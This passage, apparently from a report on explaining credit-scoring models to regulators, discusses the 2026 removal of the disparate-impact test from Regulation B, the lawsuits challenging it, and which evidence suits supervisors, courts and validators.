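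Suppose most people in our penalised district are Black. Under the effects test, an investigator could start by showing that the postcode penalty disproportionately led to refusals of Black applicants. The lender could reply that postcode improved its predictions, but it could still be liable if another model predicted about as well with a smaller racial gap in refusals. Lenders therefore had a legal reason to measure disparities, trace their causes and search for alternatives.

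The CFPB removed the test effective 21 July 2026. The new commentary, reproduced in NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, allows neutral criteria unless they act as proxies for characteristics such as race and the lender designed or applied them intending to help or harm people on that basis. An investigator would now have to find out why the lender used postcode.

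Explanation methods are poorly suited to that question. An attribution can show that postcode lowered a score by 30 points, but not whether anyone intended that, and an algorithm that learned the penalty from old records had no motive. Emails and design documents would be better evidence of intent. The change may even discourage lenders from checking for such penalties, because a lender that finds one and keeps it will have a harder time claiming ignorance. The duty to give reasons hasn't changed, so the lender must still name postcode in the adverse action notice if it was a principal reason for the refusal.

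Demand for fairness analysis may have fallen. SolasAI, a company that helps lenders detect and explain bias in their models, alleges that clients have cut their spending on its services, according to Mayer Brown's *CFPB Sued Over Fair Lending Rule Under Equal Credit Opportunity Act* (2026). SolasAI is suing the CFPB over the rule and has to show that the rule harmed it, so its claim is weak evidence about the market as a whole. Cooley reports that the OCC has also dropped disparate impact from its guidance and postponed fair-lending examinations.

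Many lenders still need disparate-impact analysis. In 2015, the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages and other home-related loans. Some state laws cover other kinds of credit. Fourteen state attorneys general announced in September that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending and other fields (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

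The same postcode penalty could therefore be challenged under federal law in a mortgage model, but only under certain states' laws in a credit card model. A lender that offers both products might find it simplest to test both models.

Two lawsuits seek to overturn the federal change. The National Fair Housing Alliance, SolasAI and two other organisations filed the first in Washington on 27 May. They argue that the Act's ban on discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics covers unequal effects, because the Supreme Court read similar words that way in employment law. The CFPB replies that the Act lacks the language about effects found in other statutes. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026) expects the lower courts to accept the plaintiffs' argument and the Supreme Court to be less receptive to it.

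The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the two sides will file arguments until 12 January 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second case on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an announcement from one of the organisations representing them. Lenders have to follow the revised rule for now.

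### Is "the regulator" one audience?

Tomsett and colleagues put everyone who audits or investigates a system into the examiner role, and many other schemes have a single category for regulators. In lending, at least four parties would fit the examiner role. A prudential supervisor, such as the Federal Reserve, tries to keep banks from failing. A consumer-protection authority, such as the CFPB or a state attorney general, looks after customers. A court settles individual disputes, and a validator works for the lender. Their duties suggest that they need different evidence.

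| Audience | Main question | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Prudential supervisor | Could this model cause dangerous losses? | Validation reports, predicted and actual defaults, stress tests |
| Consumer-protection authority | Does the lender treat its customers lawfully? | Refusal letters checked against the model, and approval rates by group where the law makes them relevant |
| Court | Did this lender break the law in this case? | The model version used at the time, expert testimony and, in some cases, evidence of intent |
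| Internal validator | Does the model work as its developers claim? | Data, code, test results and explanations of odd cases |

Suppose people in the penalised district do default slightly more often. The prudential supervisor may be content with the penalty because it makes the lender's predictions more accurate. A state attorney general may want to know whether the lender could have predicted defaults almost as well without the penalty. A federal court hearing a claim under the revised Regulation B would look for intent, and the validator would ask whether the pattern is likely to last. All four can start from an explanation that reveals the penalty, but it doesn't answer any of their questions.

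One organisation can also have more than one of these needs. The OCC's 1997 guidance on credit scoring, which it withdrew in April, had an appendix on both banks' safety and their legal compliance. Several organisations may also share the same need. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group published its own questions for AI examinations in September (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

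Suresh and colleagues' framework handles this better than a list of roles, because it records each person's objective separately from what they know. A judge and a validator may both want to know whether postcode affected a refusal, but the judge will probably need an expert to explain what a baseline is.

### Outcome tests or explanations

A prudential supervisor could reasonably ignore explanations and look at results. If borrowers default about as often as the model predicts, in every group and in both good and bad years, it may not matter that nobody can interpret the model. Outcome tests cover thousands of loans and don't depend on a post-hoc tool that may be wrong. They may also be harder to misread than a full account of a model's logic, which made people worse judges in the FCA's credit card experiment. Krishnan's argument for pursuing goals such as accuracy or non-discrimination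 directly seems stronger for a supervisor than for an applicant, who has only one outcome to look at.

But outcomes can take years to appear. A borrower may stop repaying a five-year loan in its fourth year, after the lender has made many more like it. A model can also predict well for a reason that will soon stop being true. In the earlier example of blank incomes filled in with the average, the predictions are accurate as long as the people who leave the box blank are old customers who repay reliably. If the lender starts lending online, the people who leave it blank may be new customers. Tests on past loans would not have revealed this problem, but a chart might have shown the jump in scores at $50,000.

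Refusals also limit what a validator can check. The applicant's neighbour scored 575 with the postcode penalty and would have scored 605 without it. The lender turned him down, so it will never learn whether he would have repaid. The loans it did make give only indirect evidence about the penalty. Residents of the district who score 600 would have scored 630 elsewhere, so if the penalty is unjustified, they should repay more reliably than other borrowers who score 600. A validator could notice this by comparing districts, but she would need a reason to compare them, such as seeing "−30" beside a postcode.

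Explanations can point to such problems when nobody has thought to test for them, as Kim and Doshi-Velez argued. But they don't do so reliably. Most of the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' 2020 experiment missed a fault much like the blank incomes.

A middle course is to run the model on altered applications. A validator could enter the same person with an income of $49,000, $50,000 and $51,000, or move her across the district boundary, and compare the scores. This needs no outcome data or attribution method, and an examiner could ask the bank to repeat it on the spot. As with outcome tests, the weakness is that someone has to think of what to test.

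Explanations are therefore probably most useful to supervision inside the bank, where validators can use them to decide what to test. Examiners can then ask for the test results and for a list of the oddities that validators found but chose not to pursue. The case for this division of work is based on what each kind of evidence can reveal. The experiments on explanations described earlier did not include supervisors, so they do not show whether it helps examiners catch more bad models.
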